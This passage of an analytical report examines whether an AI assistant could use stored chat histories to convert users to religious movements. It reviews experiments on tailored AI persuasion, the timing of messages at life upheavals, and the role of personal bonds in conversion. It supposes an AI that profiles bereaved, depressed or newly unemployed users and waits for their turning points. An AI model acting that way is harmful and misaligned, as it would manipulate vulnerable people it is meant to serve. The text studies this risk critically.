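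Targeted persuasion by an AI system would also be harder to hide than persuasion on a doorstep, where nobody writes the conversation down. ChatGPT users can download everything they and the assistant have written, and more than a thousand people gave such files to Roy Chowdhury and Garimella. Researchers with enough of these files could compare what an assistant told people who had mentioned a bereavement with what it told everyone else. Gloo dropped its mental-health data after one newspaper began asking questions.

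If the profiling were exposed, it would damage the stored histories as well as the operator's reputation. Users who suspected that an assistant was looking for weaknesses could turn off its memory, delete old chats or stop mentioning anything personal. The people with the most to hide would probably do so first, so the profiles would be least reliable for the people they were meant to find.

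## Whether messages fitted to the person persuade more

A profile might help a persuader decide what to say, as well as whom to approach. Premise 4 is that a tailored message persuades more than a general one. Researchers have tested this with AI in experiments involving more than 85,000 people. The experiments measured ratings, opinions and small donations, which are all very different from conversion, but they give some idea of how much more persuasive personal data makes an AI's message.

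### Three comparisons that are easy to confuse

An experiment can compare a tailored AI message with no message, with a message written by a person, or with a message the same AI wrote without personal data. Only the last comparison tests premise 4, because in the other two the tailored message may change more minds simply because the AI writes well.

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had 900 people debate questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each person argued for about ten minutes with another participant or with GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. In half of the AI debates, the researchers gave GPT-4 the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation, and told it to use this information. People rated their agreement with the proposition before and after the debate.

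In the best-known result, GPT-4 with personal data raised the odds of greater agreement with the opponent by 81.2% compared with human opponents who had no such data. That increase would turn an even chance into about 64%. The comparison changed both the persuader and the information, so it can't show how much the data alone contributed. Without the data, GPT-4 raised the odds by 21.9% over the same human opponents, a difference that could easily have been chance.

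Giving GPT-4 the data increased the odds by 48.7%, which would turn an even chance into about 60%. The original paper called this difference significant, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) reported a calculation error in *Author Correction* and withdrew the claim in September. The corrected range runs from slightly lower odds with tailoring to more than double the odds. With only 150 debates in each group, the experiment could neither establish a benefit nor rule out a large one. Human debaters who received the same data did no better than those who didn't.

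*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) still cites the 81.2% figure in support of a consensus that personalisation is decisive. That study tailors every persuasive text and gives the control group a neutral one, so it can't measure what tailoring adds either.

Few studies comparing AI and human persuaders tailor messages to the person. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) includes seven studies with 17,422 participants, and only the GPT-4 debates used personal data. Overall, AI and human persuaders did about equally well. The search ended in May 2025 and covered only studies with a human comparison, so it left out the experiments that test premise 4 most directly.

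### Ratings of tailored messages

Much of the early support for tailoring came from asking people how persuasive they found a message. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports seven small studies, with 1,788 participants in all, that used GPT-3 and ChatGPT to write advertisements and political appeals for people with particular traits. In one study, 120 people compared iPhone ads written for opposite personalities, such as outgoing and reserved, and then answered a personality questionnaire. The more extraverted they were, the more they preferred the ad for outgoing people. Openness and conscientiousness showed the same pattern, but agreeableness did not.

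In a second study of 471 people, some were told that an AI had tailored the ads to personality. This did not significantly change the matching effects, which suggests that tailoring doesn't always depend on secrecy to work, at least in ads for phones.

However, most of these studies compared a matching message with a mismatched one. An outgoing person might prefer the outgoing ad to the reserved one but like an ordinary ad just as much as the outgoing one. Only the last study, with 297 people, compared tailored ads with ads from a general prompt. The ads were for a weekend in Rome and a pair of trainers, and Matz and colleagues count the study as further evidence for tailoring.

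The effect was also weaker when people had to name a price. In one study, people one standard deviation more extraverted than average were willing to pay $33 more for the iPhone in the extraverted ad. In a later, stricter study, which was preregistered, each of 320 people saw only one version of an ad and one version of a political speech. Matching still improved the ratings, but it had no significant effect on what people said they would pay for the phone or donate to the politician.

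*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* reports a similar preference for real political ads that Facebook had shown to British users. Two groups, of 440 and 804 people, rated ten ads and gave higher ratings when an ad's language suited their own level of openness. These ratings don't measure whether the ads changed anyone's opinion.

### Changes of opinion

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) measured opinions directly in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*. In 2023 they recruited 8,587 Americans, most of whom read a 200-word message from GPT-4 on one of four political issues. Some messages used one to nine facts about the reader from a list of ten that included age, religion, occupation and party. Other messages used no personal data, and others used false details. A control group read nothing.

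The table shows how much each kind of message raised support for its position, in percentage points, compared with the control group.

| Issue | Tailored | General | Tailored to false details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 6.37 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.29 | 11.94 | 4.21 |
| Support for NATO | 5.62 | 8.37 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 1.07 | 0.14 |
| Weighted average | 4.83 | 6.20 | 3.12 |

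Hackenburg and Margetts found that general messages were significantly more persuasive than tailored ones on China and NATO, though not on average across the four issues. Each extra fact GPT-4 was given about the reader added 0.13 points, which was not significantly different from zero. Tailored messages persuaded people aged 46 and over more than they persuaded younger people, but there was no such difference by education, party or religion.

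These results come from a model that is now several generations old, and each reader saw only one message. Hackenburg and Margetts expected more capable models to tailor messages better, and thought the gains from tailoring might be larger in conversation.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger study that tested both possibilities with models available in early 2025. Its participants were 76,977 British adults, most of whom discussed a political issue with one of 19 models. Conversations typically lasted about nine minutes and moved opinion by an average of 9.4 points on a 100-point scale.

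They tried three ways of tailoring. The simplest gave the model the person's initial opinion and their written explanation of it. The second trained models on conversations that came with this information and nine other facts, including age, party and how important the issue was to the person. In the third, a separate model used the same kinds of information to choose the most promising of a dozen or more draft replies.

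Tailoring added 0.43 points on average, with a likely range of 0.22 to 0.64, and no tailoring method added more than one point. The gain is very probably real, since the range excludes zero, but it is about a twentieth of the effect of an average conversation. Telling the model to argue from facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with telling it to be as persuasive as it could. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. Ten times as much computation in the initial training would add an estimated 1.6 points.

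### Small donations

Donations are a somewhat harder test of persuasion than survey opinions, because donors give up money. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale*, gave Americans ten cents to divide between themselves and six cancer charities. Each charity had a short social media post, written by either GPT-4.5 or a person. Some posts were fitted to the reader's age group, gender, politics and religiosity. Others were general, or fitted to somebody quite different.

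In the first experiment, with 658 people, tailored posts did not raise significantly more than general ones. In the second, with 642 people, each tailored post received an average of 13.7% of the money, compared with 11.1% for each general post. The difference was statistically significant but amounted to about a quarter of a cent.

Caffier and colleagues used the same AI posts in both experiments, but for the second they had new people write the human posts, addressed to people like themselves. Better human tailoring could explain part of the change. They found no significant difference in how tailoring worked for AI and human posts, though the analysis may have been too small to detect one.

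### AI against expert persuaders

An AI might be more persuasive than human recruiters even without tailoring its messages, because it argues better. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested this with 6,923 people and models that included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. People discussed British policy questions with an AI or a human for a median of 14 minutes.

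The AI moved opinion by 8.2 points more than members of the public did, and by 5.6 points more than the best performers from a persuasion tournament. It beat 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 4.6 points, and professional canvassers by 5.9. In a separate experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something else, talking to the AI increased the average gift by about 21 pence. Talking to canvassers who had worked for a firm that raised money for the charity increased it by about 7 pence.

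The AI's advantage on policy questions seems to come mostly from how much it says. It averaged 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Across groups of persuaders, the number of claims closely predicted persuasion, whether or not the claims were accurate.

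None of these comparisons isolates tailoring, but they suggest why an AI might not need it. Hackenburg and colleagues mention that making many claims may raise the chance of hitting on one the listener finds convincing. If so, predicting which claim will work matters less for an AI that can make 37 of them in 15 minutes. The human persuaders who said they relied on stories, the other person's values or careful listening were no more persuasive than those who relied on facts.

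Of the people who had opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the various groups of human persuaders. But among people who answered a later survey, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable.

Results in advertising are similar. Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Generated Ads*, found that people whose personality matched an ad chose the AI's version 51.1% of the time and a human expert's 48.9%, effectively a tie. In another study, the ads used general principles such as authority and scarcity, and people preferred the AI's version 59.1% of the time. The AI therefore had an advantage without tailoring, but the two studies used different kinds of ad, so they don't show that tailoring removed it.

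### Why the results differ

Tailoring adds less when the general message is already good. The iPhone studies usually compared the tailored ad with one written for the opposite personality, which is easy to beat. Hackenburg and Margetts told GPT-4 to make its general messages as persuasive as possible, and the tailored ones did not beat them. Meguellati and colleagues cite another experiment, with the older GPT-3, in which tailoring added only a little to a well-written general message.

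The choice of outcome matters too, because people's ratings of a message aren't a reliable substitute for measuring their behaviour. People can find a message persuasive without being persuaded by it. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), which tests AI that adapts to a person's bodily state, describes studies in which a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality changed people's trust and empathy but did not consistently change their donations. The second charity experiment found the opposite mismatch. People rated the AI's tailored and general posts almost exactly alike, but tailored posts as a whole raised more money.

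These experiments used little personal data, but most of it was accurate because people had supplied it themselves in surveys. With so little data, a model can end up writing for a stereotype. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may have been able to predict what a typical Democrat thinks but not what a particular Democrat thinks. A message written for the typical Democrat can put off the person reading it.

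An AI that works from a user's history would have richer data but would also make mistakes. Suppose correct tailoring gains 0.43 points over a general message, as in the 2025 conversations, and tailoring to false details loses 3.08 points, the average difference between the last two columns of the table above. The AI would then have to be right 88% of the time just to match the general message. These figures come from different experiments, and the true requirement is probably lower because a real profile would seldom be wrong in every detail. But in the previous section's example, only 22% of the ordinary users a model flagged as depressed actually were.

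Tailoring also cannot help unless different people respond to different arguments. Whether they do depends partly on the topic, which *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion* treats as a separate influence. An advertiser can present a pair of trainers in many ways, and the best one depends on personal taste, but the strongest argument for sanctions on China may be much the same for everyone. Support for renewable energy was already so high that no kind of message had much effect.

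### What the small gains show about conversion

Sceptics about tailoring can point out that its benefits have stayed small as the experiments have improved. The largest study used three methods and several of the best models then available, and its range excludes an average gain of one point. The study gave the AI demographics and also people's own explanations of their views on the issue, which are arguably the most useful thing a persuader could know. If knowing a person's own reasons adds less than half a point, a record of everyday details, such as what they cooked, is unlikely to add much more.

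An AI also learns about a person during a conversation. In the 2025 study, talking to an AI was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a single message from one. Some of that gain may have come from the AI answering each person's objections, which is tailoring that requires no stored history. The "untailored" AI could therefore still fit its arguments to the person, so the 0.43 points measure what extra data adds to a conversation, which is what an AI would gain from its records. However, telling the model to draw out people's views before arguing worked worse than simply telling it to be persuasive.

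People who expect more from tailoring reply that these experiments left out most of what a user history contains. The surveys would have recorded that Elmer, one of the early converts in the 1965 study, was a factory worker without a degree, but not that he wanted to be a scholar and an inventor. Years of conversations could reveal such an ambition, and a model could connect it to a doctrine, which it could not do from a list of nine facts.

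The subject was different too. An AI can give someone deciding about a tax dozens of facts that apply to everyone. That ability may help less with someone searching for a purpose in life, who has fewer facts to go on. Seekers also differ more in what they want from an answer. The early converts' hopes ranged from getting rich to doing God's work. If each of them needed a different reason to believe the same doctrine, knowing those hopes could help much more than knowing someone's political party.

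This is the best argument for premise 4, but the history of conversion doesn't clearly support it. Those converts all accepted one doctrine, and Nichiren Shoshu told its recruits that chanting would improve whatever they wanted to improve in their lives. Listeners can fit such a broad promise to their own hopes, so a recruiter has less to gain from knowing what those hopes are.

Two studies also offer some evidence from longer histories. Park and colleagues' profiles of Reddit users only slightly improved the ranking of persuasive arguments above unpersuasive ones, but that study tested predicting which arguments persuade, not writing them. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) gave a model summaries of people's earlier conversations, but they studied relationship advice over five days, not attempts to change beliefs.

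Premise 4 is probably true for opinions but makes little difference, and nobody has tested it for conversion. If tailoring improved conversion by the same one-twentieth, an approach that would have produced 100 converts would produce about 105. In the previous section's invented example, choosing whom to approach made each contact eight times as productive. Selection would still matter far more than tailoring if that figure were several times too high. Premise 4 therefore adds little to the profiling argument unless people searching for meaning respond much more strongly to tailoring than people discussing policy do.

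### An experiment that could settle more of the dispute

To find out, researchers would need volunteers with long histories of using an assistant, and a decision about how they want to live. Trying to convert people to a movement would be hard to justify, but researchers could invite them to join something harmless that lasts several months, such as a philosophy group or regular volunteering.

The same model would write every message, with length and the number of factual claims held equal. One group would receive a general message, a second a message based on a short survey, a third a message based on their own histories, and a fourth a message based on a stranger's history. The fourth group matters because a detailed, warm message might work whether or not the details fit. Researchers could then repeat the test with conversations to see whether stored history still helps once the AI can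 ask questions.

They should count who joins and who is still attending six months later, and could also measure opinions to compare the results with earlier work. If opinions had a standard deviation of about 20 points among people who started with the same view, 700 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a three-point advantage. Recruiting that many is realistic, since Roy Chowdhury and Garimella collected histories from 1,252 people. Detecting an advantage of 0.43 points would take about 34,000 people per group, but an advantage that small would support the sceptics anyway.

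If messages based on people's own histories persuaded clearly better than messages based on either the survey or strangers' histories, that would show that the existing experiments had underestimated the effect of tailoring. If general messages persuaded just as well, it would be hard to blame the small gains on thin data or the choice of policy questions.

Joining a philosophy group is a much smaller step than conversion, but conversion is too rare for an experiment to measure a modest benefit directly. If one person in 10,000 converted after a general message, detecting a 5% relative improvement from a fitted message would take about 64 million people in each arm of the experiment.

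## Whether the moment of approach matters

Knowing a person could help an AI choose when to say something to them, even if it does little to improve what the AI says. Premise 5 is that the same message persuades more at a moment of upheaval than at other times.

A persuader can time an approach to a stage of life, such as the weeks after a bereavement or a move, to a momentary state, such as tiredness, anxiety or leisure, or to a point in the conversation, such as before or after the other person has explained their doubts. Only a stage of life can be a turning point in Lofland and Stark's sense, because a momentary state like tiredness doesn't end any commitments. Momentary states are much easier to study, though, since researchers can't randomly assign people to lose their jobs.

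Premise 5 also makes a different claim from premise 1. People who lose their jobs might be easier to convert at any time in their lives, perhaps because they have fewer close friends. In that case, knowing about the job loss would help a recruiter choose whom to approach, but timing the approach to the loss would gain nothing. Evidence for premise 5 has to show that a message is more persuasive during an upheaval than it would have been for the same person, or a similar one, in settled times.

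### After a move

Verplanken and Roy (2016), in *Empowering interventions to promote sustainable lifestyles*, tested an intervention promoting environmentally friendly behaviour in a field experiment with 800 participants. A control group received no intervention. Half of the households in each group had recently moved, and the researchers compared them with matched households that had not. Participants reported how often they did 25 things that affect the environment, at the start and again eight weeks later.

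The intervention had more effect on the recent movers, even after the researchers allowed for past behaviour, habits, intentions and values. The movers' greater openness seemed to last for three months after the move. According to the University of Bath's *Capitalise on life transitions to instil change*, the researchers thought first-time buyers were a promising audience because they are usually young and a change in their outlook might last.

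This is good evidence that a message can have more effect after an upheaval, although participants reported their own behaviour and people who move may differ from others in ways that matching misses. Verplanken and Roy explain the effect by arguing that moving disrupts habits. Someone who drives to work every day doesn't decide each morning whether to take the bus. After a move, the old route is no longer useful, so information about buses becomes relevant again.

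Religion involves habits too. A churchgoer who moves to another city has to find a new church or stop going, and sees less of the friends who might have objected to an unusual religion. But a belief about God doesn't depend on a person's surroundings the way a commuting habit does. A move could therefore help a recruiter by weakening a person's ties to people outside the group, without making the person any more willing to change their mind.

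Moving may also matter only for people who already want to change. *Habit discontinuity, self-activation, and the diminishing influence of context change* (2016) describes earlier research in which people with strong environmental attitudes drove less, but only if they had recently moved. Its own analysis of 18,053 people in a British survey indicates that a move matters less as time passes. If upheaval mainly lets people act on values they already hold, it would make a seeker more likely to join a movement but have little effect on someone who wasn't searching.

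These studies measured everyday behaviour, and the earlier studies of converts did not vary the timing of the message. Adding one question to a large persuasion experiment would be an easy way to test whether upheaval affects changes of opinion. Among the 76,977 British adults in the 2025 study of political conversations with AI, thousands had probably just moved house, lost a job or lost a relative. Researchers could compare how much these people's opinions changed with how much other participants' did.

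### Birthdays and new years

Calendar dates also mark new beginnings, which are milder than life changes but much more frequent. *The Fresh Start Effect* (Dai, Milkman and Riis, 2014) tested whether people pursue their goals more at such times. In 3,104 days of American Google data, searches for "diet" were 14.4% higher at the start of a week, 3.7% higher at the start of a month, 82.1% higher at the start of a year and 10.2% higher on the first working day after a public holiday. Searches for news, weather, laundry and gardening did not follow the same pattern.

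Dai and colleagues found similar increases in what people did. A university gym with 11,912 student members averaged 54 visits an hour, and about 15 more than that on the first day after a break. They suggest that new beginnings let people assign their failures to a past self and prompt them to think about their lives as a whole.

But nobody had sent these people a message. A gym may fill up in January even if its advertisements work no better than they do in June.

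A later trial did vary when messages went out, and found no benefit from the timing. Dai, Mao and colleagues (2017), in *Effectiveness of Medication Adherence Reminders Tied to “Fresh Start” Dates*, mailed 13,323 Americans a reminder to take their medicine for cholesterol, diabetes or blood pressure. Some reminders went out in the week before the person's birthday or three weeks after New Year's Day, and others on ordinary dates. Over the next 90 days, people had their medicine on an average of 63.3% of days. None of the timed reminders did significantly better than the ordinary ones, and the results rule out a gain of more than about three percentage points.

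Dai, Mao and colleagues point out that many New Year reminders arrived in late January, which may have been too late. They also suggest that fresh starts help people begin something new more than they help them continue an old routine. Conversion means beginning something new, so the trial doesn't refute premise 5, but it does show that the rise in gym visits at New Year is weak evidence for that premise.

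### Prompts at chosen moments

Health researchers have studied momentary states in much more detail. A just-in-time adaptive intervention is a program, usually on a phone, that uses current information about a person to decide when to offer help and often what help to offer. *Designing digital health interventions with causal inference and multi-armed bandits*, a 2025 review, distinguishes two things such a program should consider: whether the person is in a state where a change for better or worse is likely, and whether they are receptive, meaning willing to accept help just then. For example, someone who was made redundant that morning may be open to large changes in their life but not want to read about them on the train home.

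A micro-randomised trial tests when prompts work. Software decides at random, many times for each person, whether to send a prompt. An ordinary trial assigns each person only once, to either the treatment or a control group. Researchers compare what people do after a prompt with what they do at similar moments without one. They can then check whether prompts work better at certain moments, such as after a bad week.

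Golbus, Dorsch and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Push Notifications on Physical Activity and Sodium Intake*, followed 287 people with high blood pressure for up to six months. At each of four decision points a day, the software had a 25% chance of sending a notification about walking or eating less salt. There were 187,517 decision points in all. The software tailored the notifications to the time of day and the day of the week, and the walking ones also to the weather.

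The notifications about walking had no significant effect on steps in the next hour, and those about food did not change how many low-salt choices people recorded over the next day. But the food notifications nearly doubled use of the app in the following hour. That effect shrank as the notifications continued over the six months, though it never disappeared. A prompt can therefore get someone's attention without changing the behavior it targets.

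*Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health* describes a program that suggests walks. Every night, the program estimates how well each person has been responding and in which situations, and it sends fewer suggestions to people who have stopped responding.

The best evidence that a person's state matters comes from doctors in their first year of training. NeCamp, Sen and colleagues studied 1,565 of them for 26 weeks in *Assessing Real-Time Moderation for Developing Adaptive Mobile Health Interventions for Medical Interns* (2020). Each week, software chose at random whether to send each doctor notifications about mood, activity or sleep, or no notifications. After a week of low mood, notifications improved the doctors' mood, but after a week of high mood they were estimated to make it slightly worse. Natural recovery from a bad week can't explain the improvement,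 because the researchers compared weeks with and without notifications that followed equally low moods.

The effect was small. Each extra point of mood in the previous week reduced the benefit by about 0.05 points, so a three-point difference would change it by only about 0.16. The notifications also addressed the problem the person had. Unsurprisingly, advice about sleep helped doctors who had slept badly more than those who had slept well, but this doesn't suggest that tired people are more willing to accept a new doctrine.

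*A Social Support Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention for Individuals With Depressive Symptoms* reports another trial, which compared three rules for deciding when to encourage people to seek support. People followed 43% of the prompts sent in response to a need for support, compared with 22% and 23% under the other two rules. The analysis was exploratory, and people who feel they need support may have been about to look for it anyway.

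Reviews of whole programs disagree about whether choosing the moment helps. *Beyond the current state of just-in-time adaptive interventions in mental health* covers five programs. Those tested against a control group reduced symptoms more than no treatment, but not significantly more than interventions without this kind of timing. *Effectiveness of Smartphone-Based Dyadic Interventions to Increase Physical Activity in Romantic Couples* cites a more favourable review, which found moderate to large benefits over both waiting lists and other treatments. Neither review isolates the effect of timing, since these programs often adapt their content as well as their timing.

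### Adapting during a conversation

An AI can also respond to a person's state after a conversation has started. In *Sensed but Not Told*, a study from November 2026, 24 people wearing virtual-reality headsets each had four conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against opinions they held. In two of the conversations, the model received measurements of the person's heart rate and pupil size after each reply, and instructions to infer their state and choose a suitable tone.

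In the first two conversations, before participants knew about the sensing, they rated the model's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it had the measurements and 2.33 when it did not. Across all four conversations, opinions moved towards the model's position in 53% of those with measurements and 26% of those without. After the researchers told participants about the sensing, the model's ratings advantage from having the measurements fell from 1.42 points to 0.33. However, the conversations in which participants knew about the sensing always came last, so the order could explain the fall.

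These differences are large, but the measurements of people's bodies may have contributed little to them. The model received the measurements and the instructions together, so the instructions alone might have made it more persuasive. When it had both, it also made more statements and asked fewer questions, with 68% of its replies containing a question mark, compared with 92% otherwise. The researchers did not test whether it had inferred anyone's state correctly. They could test whether the measurements mattered by giving the model the same instructions with another person's heart rate.

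The study also says nothing about when to begin a conversation, since every participant had come to the laboratory to have one.

### Who writes first

To choose a moment, an assistant has to wait for the user to bring up the subject, bring it up while helping with something else, or message the user first. Waiting could take a long time, since people seldom ask an assistant for spiritual guidance.

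Other assistants besides OpenAI's dots can act first. Proton's *What is proactive AI* (2026) lists Meta's Muse and an agent from a company called Instinct among assistants that act without a prompt. Acting without a prompt may only mean finishing a task unasked, which is different from starting a conversation. In late October, Siegler wrote in *Profoundly Proactive* (2026) that Muse was still at the top of the App Store six weeks after launch, although most people had no idea what to do with such assistants.

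In April 2026, Android Authority's *Here's your first look at Google's upcoming 'Proactive Assistance' feature for Gemini* described a similar, unreleased Google feature that makes suggestions before the user asks. It draws on what is on the screen, notifications and apps that the user has chosen to share.

An AI system's ability to message a user first doesn't make the message welcome. In *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing*, 16 people spent a week with AI agents that offered suggestions while they wrote. The suggestions worked when they suited what the writer was trying to do and left the writer in control. Someone looking for work may be at a turning point and still be irritated by an unrequested message about the meaning of life.

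### What an AI could gain by waiting

The case for premise 5 rests mainly on Verplanken and Roy's experiment with household habits. If upheaval has a similar effect on conversion, the gain from timing partly overlaps with the gain from choosing whom to approach, because a recruiter who picks people at a turning point has already picked the moment. Multiplying the two gains would count that overlap twice.

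Timing itself can increase conversions when a recruiter can wait for people with settled lives to reach a turning point. As an invented example, suppose an AI has 100,000 users, and each is at a turning point for three months in every five years. An approach converts two people in 1,000 during those months and one in 1,000 at other times. If the AI approaches everyone today, 5,000 of them will be at a turning point, and it will gain 105 converts. If it waits for each person's turning point, it will gain 200 from the same number of contacts.

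An AI assistant that people use every week can wait five years for the right moment to approach each of 100,000 people, which a missionary can't do. Friends and relatives can also wait for the right moment, so timing gives an AI less of an advantage over church members who recruit people they know than over missionaries who approach strangers.

### Turning points that a persuader creates

An AI would not have to wait for a turning point in someone's life if it could persuade them that they had reached one. Rambo thought a powerful sermon could cause a crisis, and research on fresh starts gives some idea of the effect a description alone can have.

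*Using fresh starts to nudge increased retirement savings* (Beshears, Dai and colleagues, 2021) studied 6,082 employees of four American universities. In October 2013, they received a mailing that let them start saving more for retirement immediately or at a later date. Some mailings gave the later date as a number of months away. Others described an equivalent delay as "after your next birthday", after New Year or after the first day of spring.

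The descriptions that suggested a new beginning persuaded more people to choose the later date, without reducing the number who started immediately. Mailings with these descriptions raised contributions over the next eight months by roughly 25% more than the other mailings did. Mentioning Thanksgiving, Martin Luther King Day or Valentine's Day did not help, and few people in a separate survey saw those days as the start of a new cycle in their lives. All the mailings went out in the same month, so the gain came from how they described the future rather than when they arrived.

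The effect can be even stronger for smaller decisions. Behavioral Scientist's *New Year's Resolutions Failed?* describes an online survey that offered people a reminder about their goals on 20 March. Calling the date the first day of spring, instead of the third Thursday in March, increased the share who wanted the reminder by 354%.

But describing a date as a fresh start has limits. The UCLA Anderson Review reports an experiment in which people who imagined turning 30 and read a passage about how important that birthday was rated it 3.62 out of 7 as a fresh start. People who imagined turning 32 rated theirs 1.94. The imagined age and the passage both differed, so the passage may explain only part of the gap, and even 3.62 is below the middle of the scale. In the medication trial, telling people that a birthday or the new year was a chance to start afresh made no significant difference.

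Nobody lost a job or a marriage because of these descriptions. A persuader might convince a contented teacher that life is at a crossroads, but the teacher would still have the same job and family, and so would not be at a turning point by the 1965 definition.

An assistant could also affect people's commitments, because they ask it for advice about their careers and relationships. If someone resigned or left a partner after it encouraged them to, the turning point would be real. An AI that could reliably cause such changes would need a user history less, since it would not have to find people whose lives had already changed. The fresh-start experiments don't show whether an AI could do this, because choosing a date for a reminder is far easier than leaving a job.

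### Carol before, during and after

Carol, the invented bookkeeper, lost her job in March, moved to a cheaper city in April and began asking her assistant about purpose in May. Suppose the same invitation from a religious group could reach her in February, May or October.

In February, Carol still has her job, her flat and her neighbours, so by premise 5 the invitation will probably fail. But she keeps the shop's books and may have seen for months that the shop was failing. Lofland and Stark's idea of a turning point included commitments that were about to end, so hers could have begun before any event that a record would show.

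In May, she is within three months of her move. Verplanken and Roy's results suggest that a message about everyday behaviour would have more effect on her then than usual. She might therefore be more willing to try a new evening activity, possibly a religious meeting. The results don't show that she would be more willing to accept what she heard there. She may also be too busy applying for jobs to go.

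By October, six months have passed since the move. If Carol has found work and made friends, then under premise 5 the invitation should have less effect than it would have had in May. If she is still unemployed and alone, nothing has replaced her old commitments, and she is still at a turning point by the 1965 definition. The three-month limit comes from research on household habits, so it is a poor guide to when her turning point ends.

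Conversion may also take longer than the best moment lasts, as it did for Miss Lee's first converts. An invitation that reached Carol at the ideal time in May might only begin a process that continued into the following winter.

Researchers could test part of this by sending new residents an invitation to a local choir or volunteer group on a random date in their first year. Everyone would receive the same invitation, so differences in who joined and stayed would show whether the date mattered.

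## Personal bonds and long contact

In the 1965 study, a well-timed invitation was only the start. People then befriended members, kept or lost ties to outsiders who might have objected, and finally spent their days among believers. Premise 6 is that an AI can supply these bonds and this long contact, or hand the person over to others who will. A profile can't do this by itself, though it may suggest that somebody is lonely.

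Personal bonds and long contact are the best-supported part of the seven-condition model. After comparing ten case studies, Greil and Rudy considered them the only indispensable conditions.

### Friendship before belief

People usually grew fond of the group's members while they still found the doctrine doubtful or bizarre. Lofland and Stark describe the last step of conversion as "coming to accept the opinions of one's friends". Miss Lee felt as if she had come back to life among Mr. Chang's followers in Korea while she still could not agree with their message. She lived in his house because she enjoyed his company, and only later decided that the message was true. Lester still had intellectual objections weeks after he had turned his life over to Miss Lee, and she kept answering them.

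Snow and Phillips saw the same pattern in Nichiren Shoshu. Even converts recruited by strangers seemed to convert only after becoming close to someone in their local cell. Snow and Phillips suggest that a bond gives the newcomer information about the movement, makes its message more credible and adds pressure to take it seriously. An AI can provide information without a bond, but credibility and pressure depend more on who is speaking.

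People outside the group could stop a conversion only if they were close enough to notice it. Lester knew many people through campus religious groups but had no close friends among them. The German immigrant was strongly attached to his mother, but she lived in Germany, and when he told her about the doctrine, months after accepting it, she disowned him. Other converts' friends were seekers too, and encouraged them to keep investigating.

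The wife of one newly married student was unhappy about his involvement with the group. She tried to accept its doctrine but seemed embarrassed at its gatherings. One night he rushed in just before a prayer meeting and announced in tears that he was finished with the group, though he still thought its message was probably true. His marriage led him to leave months before he stopped believing.

Snow and Phillips doubt that conversion always requires weak outside ties. Nichiren Shoshu wanted its members to keep their friends, since every friend was a possible recruit, and converts often said they got on better with other people after joining. The movement also worked hard to appear respectable. The group in the 1965 study, by contrast, expected members to live together and give up their wages, so a convert's friends had much more to object to.

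A private conversation with an AI assistant resembles the German immigrant's situation, because friends and relatives can't argue against a conversion they don't know about. The secrecy only delays the argument, since they will find out when the person gives away money, leaves a job or moves house.

### From professing a belief to living by it

According to the 1965 account, people who met the first six conditions became verbal converts, who professed the doctrine. They became total converts, who acted on it, only through daily contact with committed members.

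Miss Lee's first five American converts became total converts only after she moved in with Alice and Merwin. Elmer also moved in, and Bertha and Minnie Mae lived a few dozen yards away. The group's work then took up more and more of their lives until they devoted everything they had to it.

Living among believers changed how people understood ordinary events. Members explained even the smallest incidents as part of a war between good and evil spirits, with the convert at its centre. They also talked constantly about the need to win other converts. When someone's faith wavered, a firmer believer was always there to help them through what the group called an attack of Satan. The German immigrant's sister, who had been slow to give up her flat, went from lukewarm belief to total dedication within two months of moving in, and later returned to Germany as a missionary.

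But her case doesn't prove that living with the group caused the change, because someone who agrees to give up her flat and move in with a religious group may already be close to total commitment. Miss Lee's move is somewhat better evidence because she went to the converts, although Alice and Merwin still had to let her in.

Most experiments on persuasion by AI have measured something closer to verbal conversion, and on a much smaller question. Participants could click a higher number on a survey without giving anything up. The charity experiments went a little further, but dividing a bonus of ten cents or one pound is a much smaller sacrifice than handing over a salary.

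### The recruits who hardly knew anyone

Some members of one 1970s group acted on its message within days, although they barely knew the people who had brought it. A man and a woman who called themselves Bo and Peep told audiences in the United States that UFOs would take them to heaven if they could overcome their human attachments. In *Seekers and Saucers*, Balch and Taylor (1977) estimate that the pair attracted as many as 150 followers in seven months, more than 100 of them at four meetings. About 35 people joined after a single meeting in Oregon. Robert Balch and David Taylor joined the group secretly, travelled with it for seven weeks and later interviewed 31 people who had left.

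Recruits usually spent less than six hours with Bo and Peep or their followers before deciding whether to join, and rarely had more than a week to choose. Public meetings consisted of a 15- or 20-minute talk and then questions. A second meeting followed, usually the next day. The speakers often refused to say what members ate or where their money came from, because they wanted people to base their decision on the message alone.

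New members then had to find the camp by themselves. On one occasion, nine people decided to join and had four days to reach a post office 800 miles away, where someone had scribbled directions in the Zip Code book. All nine reached the camp on time. Each member had a partner, but the group discouraged friendship even between partners and told members not to help each other put up tents.

Some of these people had left good jobs, homes and even small children. Judged by their actions, they were total converts, yet they had formed almost no bonds with members and had little contact with them.

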